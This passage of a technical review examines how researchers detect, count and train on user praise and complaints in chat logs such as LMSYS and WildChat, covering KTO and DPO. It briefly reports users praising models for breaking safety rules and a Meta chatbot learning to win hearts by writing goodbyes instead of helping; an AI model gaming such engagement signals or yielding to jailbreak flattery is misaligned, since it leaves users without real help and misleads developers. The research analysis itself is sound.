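Later projects used stronger models, so their labels are probably better, but they published less evidence of this. Peng and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it only the user's previous message, the response and the follow-up, which avoids the difficulty of long conversations. They told it to use neutral as the default label and to choose another only when there was "strong and explicit evidence" for it.

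Before labelling, Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese conversations and removed user messages shorter than five words. If they applied that limit to follow-up messages too, they would have removed some of the easiest reactions to recognise, such as "Thank you!" and "That's incorrect".

The researchers first had the model sort 10,000 follow-up messages into positive, neutral and negative, and checked 200 of the results by hand. They describe its accuracy on positive and negative messages as high but give no percentage. Only 17% of the 10,000 were negative and 1% positive, so a random 200 would contain about 34 negative messages and two positive ones. After a later round of label corrections, they examined 100 examples from the finished dataset and found "little noise", again without giving a figure.

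For a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, two of the researchers checked about 1,000 examples for complaints that reflected personal taste rather than a poor response. They removed any that either of them flagged, which left 948. By that count, roughly one complaint in ten was a matter of taste.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reported a much higher figure in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They replaced Mixtral with Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and searched English conversations from the ShareLM collection. Their new prompt includes an instruction to ignore normal conversation and defines two of the categories more narrowly. A repeated request now counts only if the assistant failed to address it the first time. A request for clarification counts only if it expresses doubt or asks the assistant to verify its answer,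 so a user who just wants more information should no longer count as complaining.

They then had Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, decide whether addressing each complaint would improve the answer for anyone else who asked the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan has a real objection, but most people who want a pasta recipe don't share it. Gemini kept 47.9% of the complaints. This differs from Peng's one in ten partly because the definitions differ, since Gemini also had to reject complaints that depended on the user's own circumstances. It may also have rejected some messages that were never feedback.

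A human annotator reviewed 165 of Gemini's filtering decisions, judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and lacked the expertise to assess the rest. The researchers don't list Qwen's extraction of the feedback among the automated stages they checked by hand.

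## How common feedback is and what prompts it

Published estimates of how common feedback is range from about 13% of conversations to 92% of follow-up messages. The estimates come from the same two logs, but the researchers used different units, definitions and labellers. In the table, "conversations" means those with more than one exchange, because a single exchange can't contain feedback.

| Study | Log | What counts as feedback | Rate | Labeller |
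|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS | Any of five categories | 77 of 223 conversations (34.5%) | One of the researchers |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS | Same | 115,312 of 334,319 conversations (34.5%) | Mixtral |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS | Same | 454 of the first 1,000 conversations (45.4%) | Mixtral |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | WildChat | Same | 485 of the first 1,000 conversations (48.5%) | Mixtral |
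| Shi and colleagues | WildChat | Any of 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction | 12.8% of 148,715 conversations | GPT-4 |
| Jin and colleagues | WildChat | Another try at the same task, with feedback | 26.51% of user messages (36.4% of follow-ups) | GPT-4o |
| Peng and colleagues | WildChat | Explicit criticism or approval | 18% of 10,000 follow-ups | gpt-oss-120b |
| Liu and colleagues | LMSYS | Any of five categories | 106 of 148 follow-ups (72%) | The researchers |
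| Liu and colleagues | WildChat | Same | 165 of 179 follow-ups (92%) | The researchers |

### Why the rates differ

Reported rates differ partly because some are measured per message and others per conversation. The 334,319 LMSYS conversations contain about a million follow-up messages, and Mixtral extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from them, about 17 for every 100 follow-ups, which is very close to Peng's 18%. A modest rate per message becomes a high rate per conversation because users have several chances to react. If each follow-up had a 15% chance of containing feedback, a conversation with three follow-ups would contain some about 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). A log of long conversations will therefore have a higher rate per conversation than a log of short ones, even if its users are no more critical.

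Don-Yehiya's hand count and machine count both found feedback in 34.5% of conversations, but the match is mostly luck. Mixtral found more feedback than the human annotator did in the same conversations (134 pieces against 101). It also flagged 45.4% of the first 1,000 conversations in the log, far above its average for the whole log. The hand-labelled conversations came from the first 300, and these early conversations seem to contain more feedback than usual. Scaling down the human count in the same proportion suggests that very roughly 26% of conversations in the full log contain feedback. The difference between the two logs in the first 1,000 conversations (454 and 485 with feedback) is small enough to be chance.

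Shi's 12.8% is lower, and it is a maximum because it adds 5,447 conversations with a satisfied message to 13,582 with a dissatisfied one, so a conversation with both counts twice. The true figure is between 9.1% and 12.8%. GPT-4 marked 35,897 of 628,467 messages as satisfied or dissatisfied. The 628,467 probably include only users' messages, since otherwise the average conversation would have barely two exchanges. Without the opening requests, which can't contain feedback, the rate is about 7.5% of follow-ups.

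Jin and colleagues describe their 26.51% as a share of all user messages in WildChat, but this cannot be quite right. Opening requests make up 27.07% of their total, which implies 3.7 user messages per conversation, while they give the log's average as 2.54. They evidently left out conversations with a single exchange. With those included, the share would be about 22%. The more useful denominator is follow-up messages:

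26.51 / (100 − 27.07) = 36.4%

By the same calculation, 55.4% of follow-ups are new requests, 6.5% are repeats without feedback and 1.7% are praise.

Jin's 36.4% is about twice the 17% of follow-ups that Peng and colleagues classified as negative in a newer release of the same log. Related follow-up questions probably account for a little over half of that gap. They make up about 11% of Peng's sample and count as neutral there, but Jin's examples suggest that many of them would count as re-attempts with feedback in Jin's classification. GPT-4o also had less information, because Jin's labelling prompt contains two of the user's requests but not the model's response. GPT-4o could therefore detect that a user was still working on the same task, but not whether the response had failed.

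Peng and colleagues also filtered their data heavily before counting anything. They removed requests that needed images, web searches or other tools, requests that referred to an outside document, questions about the model's identity, and anything with more than 20 turns of history. A text-only chatbot was likely to get some of these requests wrong, so the filter may have removed many complaints.

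Liu's rates are much higher than anyone else's. The 72% for LMSYS is high because Liu and colleagues relabelled only conversations in which Don-Yehiya's annotator had already found feedback. They drew the 34 WildChat conversations at random, so such selection doesn't explain the 92% there. Those conversations were long, averaging more than five follow-ups each, but a rate of 92% would mean that very few follow-ups were new requests, which make up more than half of Jin's. The counts also conflict with the three-label scores for the detector, which imply that only about a quarter of the messages in these conversations contain feedback, in line with the other studies. The 72% and 92% are therefore unreliable estimates of how common feedback is in either log.

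A reasonable working estimate is that about one follow-up in six explicitly reacts to the previous response. The estimate rises to roughly one in three if requests for changes and related questions also count. The studies disagree mostly about these requests and questions.

### Later messages

All the studies that looked at position found more feedback later in a conversation. In Jin's analysis, re-attempts with feedback make up 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn, compared with 36.4% of follow-ups overall. Liu's hand-labelled counts also rise, though they start very high in WildChat.

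| User message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The 86 later messages in the bottom row came from at most 29 WildChat conversations, so a few persistent users could account for the result.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that LMSYS conversations with feedback average 5.5 exchanges, against 2 for the whole log. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because two thirds of the logged conversations have only one exchange. Among conversations with at least two exchanges, the average is about 4.0 overall and about 3.2 for those without detected feedback. Feedback comes, on average, in the third turn, so most users who complain do so fairly early.

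One possible reason for the increase is that users become more critical as a conversation goes on, perhaps because models lose track of long tasks. It's also likely that users whose first answer was good enough have already left, so those still typing at the sixth message are disproportionately people who haven't got what they wanted. This could raise the rate even if no individual user became more critical.

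The last reason concerns Jin's labelling prompt, which compares each message with an earlier one that the template calls the "initial request". If GPT-4o compared every message with the opening request, a user who had asked for a story and was now adjusting the seventh chapter could easily seem to be retrying the original task. Long conversations tend to be about one project, so this would inflate the rate most in the later turns, and some of the 83% is probably ordinary collaboration.

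Later messages have the highest rate of complaints, but researchers discard many of them. Peng set a limit of 20 turns, and Jin and colleagues excluded conversations with more than 10 turns from their training data to keep the conversations focused and coherent.

### The kinds of feedback, and the scarcity of praise

The 101 pieces of feedback that Don-Yehiya's annotator found in LMSYS break down as follows:

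- 37 repeated or rephrased requests
- 24 requests for clarification
- 18 errors pointed out with a correction
- 13 errors pointed out without a correction
- 9 cases of praise

In the last two groups, 22 pieces in all, users mostly indicate only whether the response was good or bad. In the other 79, they give at least some idea of what was missing or wanted. WildChat users are similar, since Jin's re-attempts with feedback outnumber those without by more than five to one. These re-attempts are also long enough that a typical complaint is closer to a revised instruction than to "that's wrong". They average 272 characters, compared with 725 for an opening request, and the average piece of feedback in LMSYS is 52.5 tokens long, or roughly 40 English words.

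Praise is rare in every study. The ratio of complaints to praise varies far more than the frequency of praise itself.

| Study | Praise or satisfaction, share of follow-ups | Negative messages for each positive one |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by hand | about 1% | 10 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by machine | about 1% | about 15 |
| Shi and colleagues | about 1.7% | 3.4 |
| Jin and colleagues | 1.7% | 21 |
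| Peng and colleagues, first sample | 1% | 17 |

The first two rows are compatible, since nine positive cases are too few to distinguish a ratio of 10 from one of 15. Shi's ratio is low because GPT-4 found relatively few complaints and their signs of satisfaction include jokes and curiosity as well as thanks. Jin's is high because their definition of a re-attempt is broad. Counting repeats without feedback as well would make the ratio 25.

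A broader definition of positive feedback raises the count. When Peng and colleagues labelled the rest of their data, they used their five-level scale, which doesn't require open praise for a positive label. The finished dataset has about 186,000 examples. From the number they added in a later step, it appears that about 42,000 were positive and 131,000 negative before that step. That is roughly three negative examples for each positive one, compared with 17 in the earlier count. Open praise can't have become that much more common between the two counts, so most of the extra positive labels must come from messages without it.

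Jin and colleagues suggest that praise is scarce because satisfied users often just end the conversation. If so, many of the best responses come at the end of a conversation, and a search of follow-up messages will miss them. A developer looking for examples of good responses in the million conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M has only about 10,500 detected cases of praise, and some of those are detection errors.

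### Whether better models get more feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is becoming more common as models improve. They think people expect more of better models and talk to them more naturally, and so react as they would to another person. As evidence, they compare their LMSYS sample with the Self-Feeding Chatbot conversations from 2019. Petrak's annotators found 11 pieces of feedback in a random 100 of those conversations. The LMSYS sample contains 92 complaints in 223 conversations, or about 41 per 100, not counting praise, which Petrak's scheme doesn't cover.

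The annotators marked 48 errors in the same 100 conversations, and users reacted to fewer than a quarter of them. The low figure is therefore not explained by a lack of errors.

The difference is large, but better models are only one of several possible causes. The 2019 chatbot was built for small talk, where people have less reason to correct a strange remark than they would to report that code they need doesn't run. The older system also asked for feedback when it estimated that the user was unhappy, so users may have volunteered less. Different people labelled the two sets, and the conversations may have differed in length, which strongly affects any rate per conversation. One dataset from each period is not enough to separate these explanations.

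The newer WildChat logs offer a partial check on whether better models draw much more feedback. Their conversations were with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are generally stronger than the Vicuna-13B that answered about half of the LMSYS conversations. Mixtral detected feedback in 48.5% of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations and 45.4% of those from LMSYS, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sites also attracted different users, so this evidence is weak too. Comparing the 25 models within LMSYS-Chat-1M would be more informative, because they served the same site over the same few months.

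Better models could also reduce feedback by making fewer mistakes, or shift it towards requests for clarification, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect. Jin and colleagues add that users would probably give more feedback if they knew models learned from it. Neither log can be used to test this, since users had no reason to think that a complaint would improve anything beyond the next answer.

### What users had asked for

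A complaint may have as much to do with the request as with the response. Liu and colleagues examined three possible influences: how toxic the user's message was, how well written the request was, and whether the model had refused it. For each log, they compared examples followed by a complaint, examples followed by praise, and a random sample, with about 1,000 examples in each group. They identified the complaints and praise with their automatic detector. In their own three-label test, only about 30% of the complaints and 26% of the praise it reported were genuine, so all the comparisons are approximate.

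Refusals prompted few of the complaints. Liu and colleagues converted the models' responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and looked for a cluster of refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the share was much the same whether the user went on to complain, give praise or do neither. The researchers conclude that users complain mainly about poor answers. Their method could have missed partial refusals, in which a model apologises for being a language model and then answers anyway, but even twice as many refusals would account for only a small part of the complaints. Peng and colleagues found only 572 complaints about justified refusals in their dataset, though correcting them had a large effect on training.

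Liu and colleagues measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for rude or hateful language. In both logs, the messages that preceded praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of these conversations and found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Messages that preceded complaints were also slightly more toxic than average in LMSYS, but not noticeably in WildChat.

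The quality of requests was scored from 0 to 1 using a published rubric with seven criteria, such as whether a request is specific, requires knowledge of a field, or involves solving a problem.

| Log | Followed by | Specificity | Domain knowledge | Creativity | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Anything (random sample) | 0.312 | 0.346 | 0.210 | 0.311 |
| LMSYS | Complaint | 0.222 | 0.236 | 0.166 | 0.231 |
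| LMSYS | Praise | 0.124 | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.181 |
| WildChat | Anything (random sample) | 0.242 | 0.388 | 0.236 | 0.314 |
| WildChat | Complaint | 0.240 | 0.376 | 0.254 | 0.317 |
| WildChat | Praise | 0.168 | 0.284 | 0.546 | 0.331 |

In LMSYS, the requests that led to either kind of feedback were vaguer than average. This makes sense for complaints, because a vague request forces the model to guess, and the user then has to explain what they meant. The timing of feedback may also contribute. Feedback is most common late in a conversation, where the preceding message may be something like "give me 20 more", which scores badly on specificity when read alone, even if the conversation makes it clear.

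WildChat shows no such pattern for complaints. The average for complaints is almost identical to that of the random sample, so poorly written requests don't explain why people complain in this log, which better resembles everyday use.

Praise in LMSYS followed the weakest requests. Liu and colleagues read these requests and found many attempts at jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to ignore its safety rules. These users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who trained on this praise as a sign of quality would reward the model for giving in.

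In WildChat, the requests followed by praise had the highest average scores. Liu and colleagues think this may reflect users thanking the model for good answers to concrete, challenging requests, but the individual scores don't support this very well. These requests scored below the random sample on specificity, domain knowledge, problem solving and technical accuracy. They scored much higher on creativity (0.546 against 0.236), and without that criterion their average would be below the random sample's. The praise seems to come more from users enjoying stories than from users rewarding good answers to hard requests, which would fit a log in which a small number of users wrote a lot of fiction.

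Detection errors may also have produced some of the difference. If only 26% of the LMSYS "praise" group was genuine and the rest resembled the random sample, the group's average would be at least about 0.23, even if every genuinely praised request scored zero. The reported average is 0.181, so the detector must have been choosing unusual requests even when it was wrong about the praise. In WildChat, it may have mistaken a character's thanks in a story for the user's. The jailbreaking result is more reliable because the researchers found it by reading the conversations, although they don't say how many.

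### The users who say nothing

Shi and colleagues warn that a dataset built from feedback has a selection bias. They say users are about twice as likely to give feedback in words when they are dissatisfied, so the data may mostly reflect the preferences of dissatisfied people, who could be a minority. They recommend finding ways to include satisfied and neutral users.

Complaints outnumber praise, and the bias toward complaining is probably real. But the counts can't establish its size, because nobody knows how many dissatisfied users stayed silent. If 10 responses in 100 are bad and half of those draw a complaint, the log will contain five complaints. It will also contain five if 30 responses are bad and only one in six of those draws a complaint. A developer would want to respond very differently to the second case, where the model gives bad responses three times as often.

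The 2019 conversations are old but useful, because annotators marked the errors as well as the reactions. Users reacted at most 11 times to 48 errors, so most mistakes drew no reaction. People who use a chatbot for work may complain more often, but it would still be unsafe to assume a response was good just because nobody objected.

Users also differ in how they give feedback. When Jin and colleagues grouped WildChat's conversations by user, they found that some people gave little feedback while others had clear and consistent habits, such as repeatedly asking for analogies. The second group will be overrepresented in any dataset of complaints, and a model trained on that data may learn the habits of people who like to give instructions.

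### Complaints that apply to everyone

Even a genuine complaint may be useful only to the person who made it. In the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash classified 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to everyone who asks the same question. By that measure, slightly more than half would be unsuitable for training a general-purpose model. If the same proportion held for the 17% of follow-ups that Peng's labeller marked as negative, about one follow-up in twelve would contain a complaint of general use.

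The researchers' scheme classifies the request to make a pasta recipe vegan as an error pointed out with a correction, usually the most valuable category, even though the recipe contained no error. The user hadn't said it needed to be vegan. A model trained on this feedback might start giving vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. A detailed complaint can therefore be less suitable for general training than a blunt "that's incorrect" about a wrong date.

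The 47.9% depends on where the researchers drew the line. Their prompt counts a complaint as general if it identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or missing information that is crucial. It excludes anything "purely subjective", and gives "Make it shorter" and "I don't like your tone" as examples. This is a strict rule, because some matters of taste are close to unanimous. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their messages:

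| Preference | Share of users | Opposite preference | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 36.0% | Expansive and informative | 49.9% |
| Suitable for beginners | 24.1% | Expert-level | 59.8% |
| Casual and humorous | 4.9% | Serious and formal | 84.5% |
| Clearly structured | 77.1% | Free-form | 9.1% |

The remaining users had no clear preference. Don-Yehiya's rule seems right for length, since shortening every answer would please about a third of these users and annoy half. It seems less suited to tone, because it would discard a complaint that an answer is too jokey as personal, even though most of the other users would apparently agree. The inferred preferences are also uncertain, because someone who asks for help with a cover letter will seem to prefer a formal tone, whatever tone they like in conversation.

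The human check of Gemini's decisions may overstate their reliability, because the annotator could see Gemini's verdict and reasoning before deciding. Two people working independently would probably have disagreed more often, especially about whether a missing detail was "crucial".

Personal complaints are still useful if the developer knows who made them. The vegan user would presumably like the next recipe to be vegan too, and Jin and colleagues therefore trained models on summaries of each user's preferences. A developer who wants one model for everybody has to separate the two kinds of complaint first, often using only a single line from a user who didn't explain why they wanted the change.

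## Training on praised responses and against criticised ones

The simplest way to train on feedback is to teach the model to imitate the responses users praised and avoid the ones they complained about. This uses only whether the feedback is positive or negative. The developer doesn't have to work out what the user wanted, so even a blunt "that's incorrect" is usable.

SFT can use the praised responses, but the criticised ones need a method that learns from bad examples. DPO doesn't suit chat logs because it needs two responses to the same request, and a log usually has only one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that repeated or rephrased requests might supply pairs, since the model answers much the same request twice, but these requests are only one of their five categories of feedback.

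### How KTO learns from single responses

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only single responses, each marked good or bad. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO minimises the average of this loss over all the examples:

loss = λ − v

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the response was good

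v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the response was bad

The symbols mean the following:

- r = log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where x is the request and y is the response. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. A positive r means that training has made the response more likely.
- z₀ is the reference point. It is the average r of the responses that the model would now write itself, which measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy. Its technical name is the KL divergence between the two.
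- σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. It turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number, often 0.1, that controls how quickly v levels off as r moves away from z₀.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable responses, and λ is whichever of them applies.

Suppose β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. Before training, r and z₀ are zero, so v and the loss are both 0.5. If training makes each word of a praised 200-word response 5% more probable, r rises to about 10. The loss then falls to about 0.27 if z₀ is still zero, but stays at about 0.5 if z₀ has also risen to 10.

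Computing the reference point exactly would mean generating new responses throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by matching each request with the response to a different request in the same batch, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. If a model becomes more likely to write "You're welcome!" whatever the user asked, r rises for the mismatched pairs too. This raises the reference point, so the loss hardly improves. The loss improves more if the model learns which response suits which request.

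DPO's loss is −log σ(β(r_w − r_l)), where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The rejected response serves as the reference point, so DPO needs a rejected response for each preferred one.

The weights can compensate for the scarcity of praise in KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Mixtral detected about 15 complaints for each instance of praise, each praised response would therefore need 15 to 22.5 times the weight of a criticised one. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples from a training set for Llama-7B and adjusted the weights, KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs. Those examples came from established preference datasets, though, and praise detected in chat logs is probably much less reliable.

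They also argue that KTO copes well with wrong labels. The curve σ is nearly flat at both ends, so an example whose r is far from z₀ has almost no effect on training. If a response marked as good keeps becoming less likely as the model learns from other examples, KTO gradually stops pushing its probability up. This protection is absent at the start of training, when r is zero for every example. The curve is steepest there, so correct and incorrect labels have equal influence. Correct labels can outweigh occasional errors, but KTO would struggle if most of the labels were wrong. The flat ends of the curve may also cause KTO to ignore difficult examples whose labels are right.

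### A first result on older models

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested both kinds of training on the feedback they had extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They set aside a fifth of the praised responses for validation and used the remaining 8,448 to fine-tune Mistral-7B and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. All three had been pretrained to continue text but not trained as chatbots.

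Each fine-tuned model and its pretrained version then wrote the next response in conversations from OpenAssistant, a separate dataset. A human annotator chose the better response without knowing which model had written it. GPT-4 and two reward models, Eurus-RM-7b and FsfairX-LLaMA3, also compared the responses. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model's response was judged better.

| Model | Training data | Human | GPT-4 | Eurus | FsfairX |
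|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Praised responses | 69% | 65% | 31% | 48% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Praised responses | 81.5% | 74% | 38% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | Praised responses | 77% | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | Random chats | – | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | Praised responses, then KTO | – | 79% | 74% | 75% |

The one annotator clearly preferred the fine-tuned models but judged only 100 pairs per model, so each human win rate has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, even before allowing for one person's tastes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that larger models gained more. GPT-4's verdicts fit that conclusion, but the human win rate was highest for the middle-sized model.

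The reward models' ratings of the Pythia models differed from the annotator's, and Eurus even rated the untrained versions higher. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the reward models had been trained only on responses from stronger models and so rated those from weak models inaccurately. For Mistral-7B, all four evaluations gave close results.

### How much of the gain comes from praise

A win over a pretrained model is weak evidence that praise is useful, because almost any set of real conversations would teach that model to reply like an assistant. Without chat training, a model given a question may continue the text with more questions or ramble after answering.

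Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on an equally large random sample of chats from the same log. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model beat the pretrained model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised responses. The model trained on praised responses led by 6 points with Eurus as the judge and by 4 with FsfairX. Depending on the judge, training on random chats produced 70% to 89% of the gain from training on praised responses, where the gain is the win rate above the 50% expected from two equal models.

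The two fine-tuned models were never compared directly, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives an estimate of the result. If one model beats a common opponent 78% of the time and another beats it 75% of the time, the first should beat the second in about 54% of comparisons. Based on the reward models' judgments, the figure would be 55% to 57%. This advantage is small, and it was measured on only one model, without a human check.

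Even this may not all be due to praise. Praised responses always come from conversations with at least two exchanges, while most conversations in the log have only one. If the random sample had the same mix as the log, it would have given the model less practice with long conversations, which made up part of the test. Stronger models may also have received more of the praise, which would make the praised responses better for that reason alone.

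However, detection errors probably reduced the measured benefit. In the hand-labelled test, less than half of what Mixtral marked as feedback was real feedback. If many of the 8,448 "praised" responses had drawn no praise, the experiment compared a random sample with a partly random one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned Mistral-7B with KTO. As bad examples they used only responses that users had called wrong, with or without a correction, because they considered these complaints the clearest. They discarded many of these examples to balance the good and bad ones, although KTO's weights could have done this without losing data. They describe the improvement as 1 to 3 points, but the win rates rose by 1 point with GPT-4, 3 with FsfairX and 4 with Eurus.

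They conclude that the complaints are useful. The gain appears with all three judges, but the KTO model also had an extra round of training. A fairer control would have had the same extra training on the same responses, with the good and bad labels shuffled. The small gains are consistent with the results of Ethayarajh and colleagues, who compared several alignment methods, including DPO, on Pythia and Llama models and found virtually no improvement over SFT alone for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

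### KTO on a model that can already chat

Liu and colleagues ran a harder test, because one of their two models, Vicuna-7B, had already been trained to chat. They used KTO to train it and the other model, Mistral-7B, on praised and criticised responses, once from LMSYS-Chat-1M and once from WildChat.

GPT-4 judged the models' responses on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions and a maximum score of ten. WildBench has 1,024 tasks from the same source as WildChat, 500 of which were used, and its scores can be negative. Its tasks are on average more than five times as long as MT-Bench's and somewhat more complex.

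| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO, LMSYS | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| KTO, WildChat | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

Vicuna-7B's score barely rose on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench, whichever log it was trained on. The 1.7-point drop with WildChat could be chance, since scores from the paper's other training methods typically varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. The 4.7-point drop with LMSYS is harder to attribute to chance, although the paper gives no such range for KTO.

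Mistral-7B improved a great deal with WildChat and only slightly with LMSYS. Most likely, it learned how to answer from the responses KTO trained it to imitate, and those in WildChat came from stronger models. The same model reached 49.0 and 56.2 on WildBench when Liu and colleagues trained it, without any feedback, on new GPT-4o-mini answers to random requests from the two logs. For a model that could not yet chat, the quality of the examples evidently mattered far more than users' reactions to them.

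These results don't rule out a benefit from accurate labels, because Liu and colleagues' labels were probably inaccurate. If their detector did as badly here as in their three-label test, most of the "good" responses had received no praise and most of the "bad" ones had received no complaint, which is probably more noise than KTO can tolerate.

Liu's experiments appear to be the only ones from 2025 or 2026 that use these logs to train on polarity alone. Nobody seems to have repeated them with a stronger detector or a recent model.

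Another difficulty is that a recent model may already be better than the responses in the log. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the responses in WildFeedback, the part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues selected for its feedback. The model's score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, it fell from 58.1 to 51.2.

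Kleine Buening and colleagues attribute this partly to the older models that generated some of the responses, and note that users were dissatisfied at some point in more than half of the conversations. Keeping only the praised responses would remove many of the failures. But a user who thanked GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 was judging it by the standards of the time, so a newer model could still get worse by copying the answer.

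### Why praise can be a bad target

More accurate detection wouldn't solve every problem, because people praise responses for reasons other than quality. Some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M praised models for breaking their safety rules. Thanks also tend to come at the end of a conversation. A user who writes "thank you" after an hour of debugging may be grateful for the whole session, but the model is trained to imitate only the last response.

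Meta's experience with a similar signal shows what can go wrong. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart, or "Love", that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. A heart is a click, so it isn't naturally occurring feedback, but like thanks, it is rare (about one message in 1,000 gets one) and often closes a conversation warmly.

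Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from real users.

They then used it as a training target for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions with live users, each on at least a million prompts:

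| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model had learned to get hearts by writing goodbyes more often, sometimes in reply to gibberish and several times in a row, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both versions trained for hearts also wrote about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

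Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely love. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem. Training a model only to imitate praised responses does not include a safety reward.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how chat models in commercial use were repeatedly improved, reports related problems with thumbs-up clicks. When the model asked a clarifying question, users often waited and clicked on the final answer instead. Models trained to predict clicks therefore rated long answers above useful questions. They also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

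The ratio of positive to negative clicks also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type of task instead of judging the answer. The same could happen with WildChat, where the requests that led to detected praise involved far more creativity than average. Good examples chosen by that praise would include many stories and relatively little technical work. *CharacterFlywheel* did not train directly on clicks and used them only as an additional score when ranking candidate responses.

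When a user criticises a response, KTO lowers its probability without indicating what should replace it. After the request to make the pasta vegan, KTO would make a good recipe less likely for everyone. And if the model in training was already unlikely to write the criticised response, lowering its probability further reduces the loss but may hardly change what the model writes.

A bare complaint can still carry some information. In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and asked Qwen3-8B to improve the results. It fixed 49.2% of the errors without any feedback and 59.5% when told only that something was wrong. Gemini-3-Flash, a more capable model, gained less, from 86.3% to 89.7%. The study tested revision without any training, and the complaint was always justified. When the feedback also explained how to fix the error, Qwen3-8B succeeded 80.8% of the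 time, so training only on whether feedback is positive or negative probably discards much of the information in a detailed complaint.

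## Rewriting criticised responses to make preference pairs

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but a chat log usually has only one. If the user's complaint is detailed, a language model can use it to write a new version of the criticised response, called a guided rewrite. The rewrite is used as the better response in a preference pair and the original as the worse one.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks about "the structure of a literature", probably meaning a literature review. After the first answer, the user writes, "could write it more precisely and not too elementary?" GPT-4 infers that this user prefers precise answers that are not too elementary, and answers the original question again to fit that preference. The training prompt stops before the complaint, so the model has to learn to give the more precise answer the first time.

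### The DPO objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of preference training, which is to raise the average reward of a model's responses without letting it drift far from a frozen copy of itself. A positive number β sets the penalty for drifting. For any reward r, the model that best balances the two aims has a known form, with x, y and π_ref as in KTO:

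π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the frozen copy's probabilities and scales up those of high-reward responses. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it is impractical because it is a sum over every possible response, but the equation can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses. Both responses answer the same request, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Written out in full, the DPO loss therefore depends only on probabilities the two models can supply:

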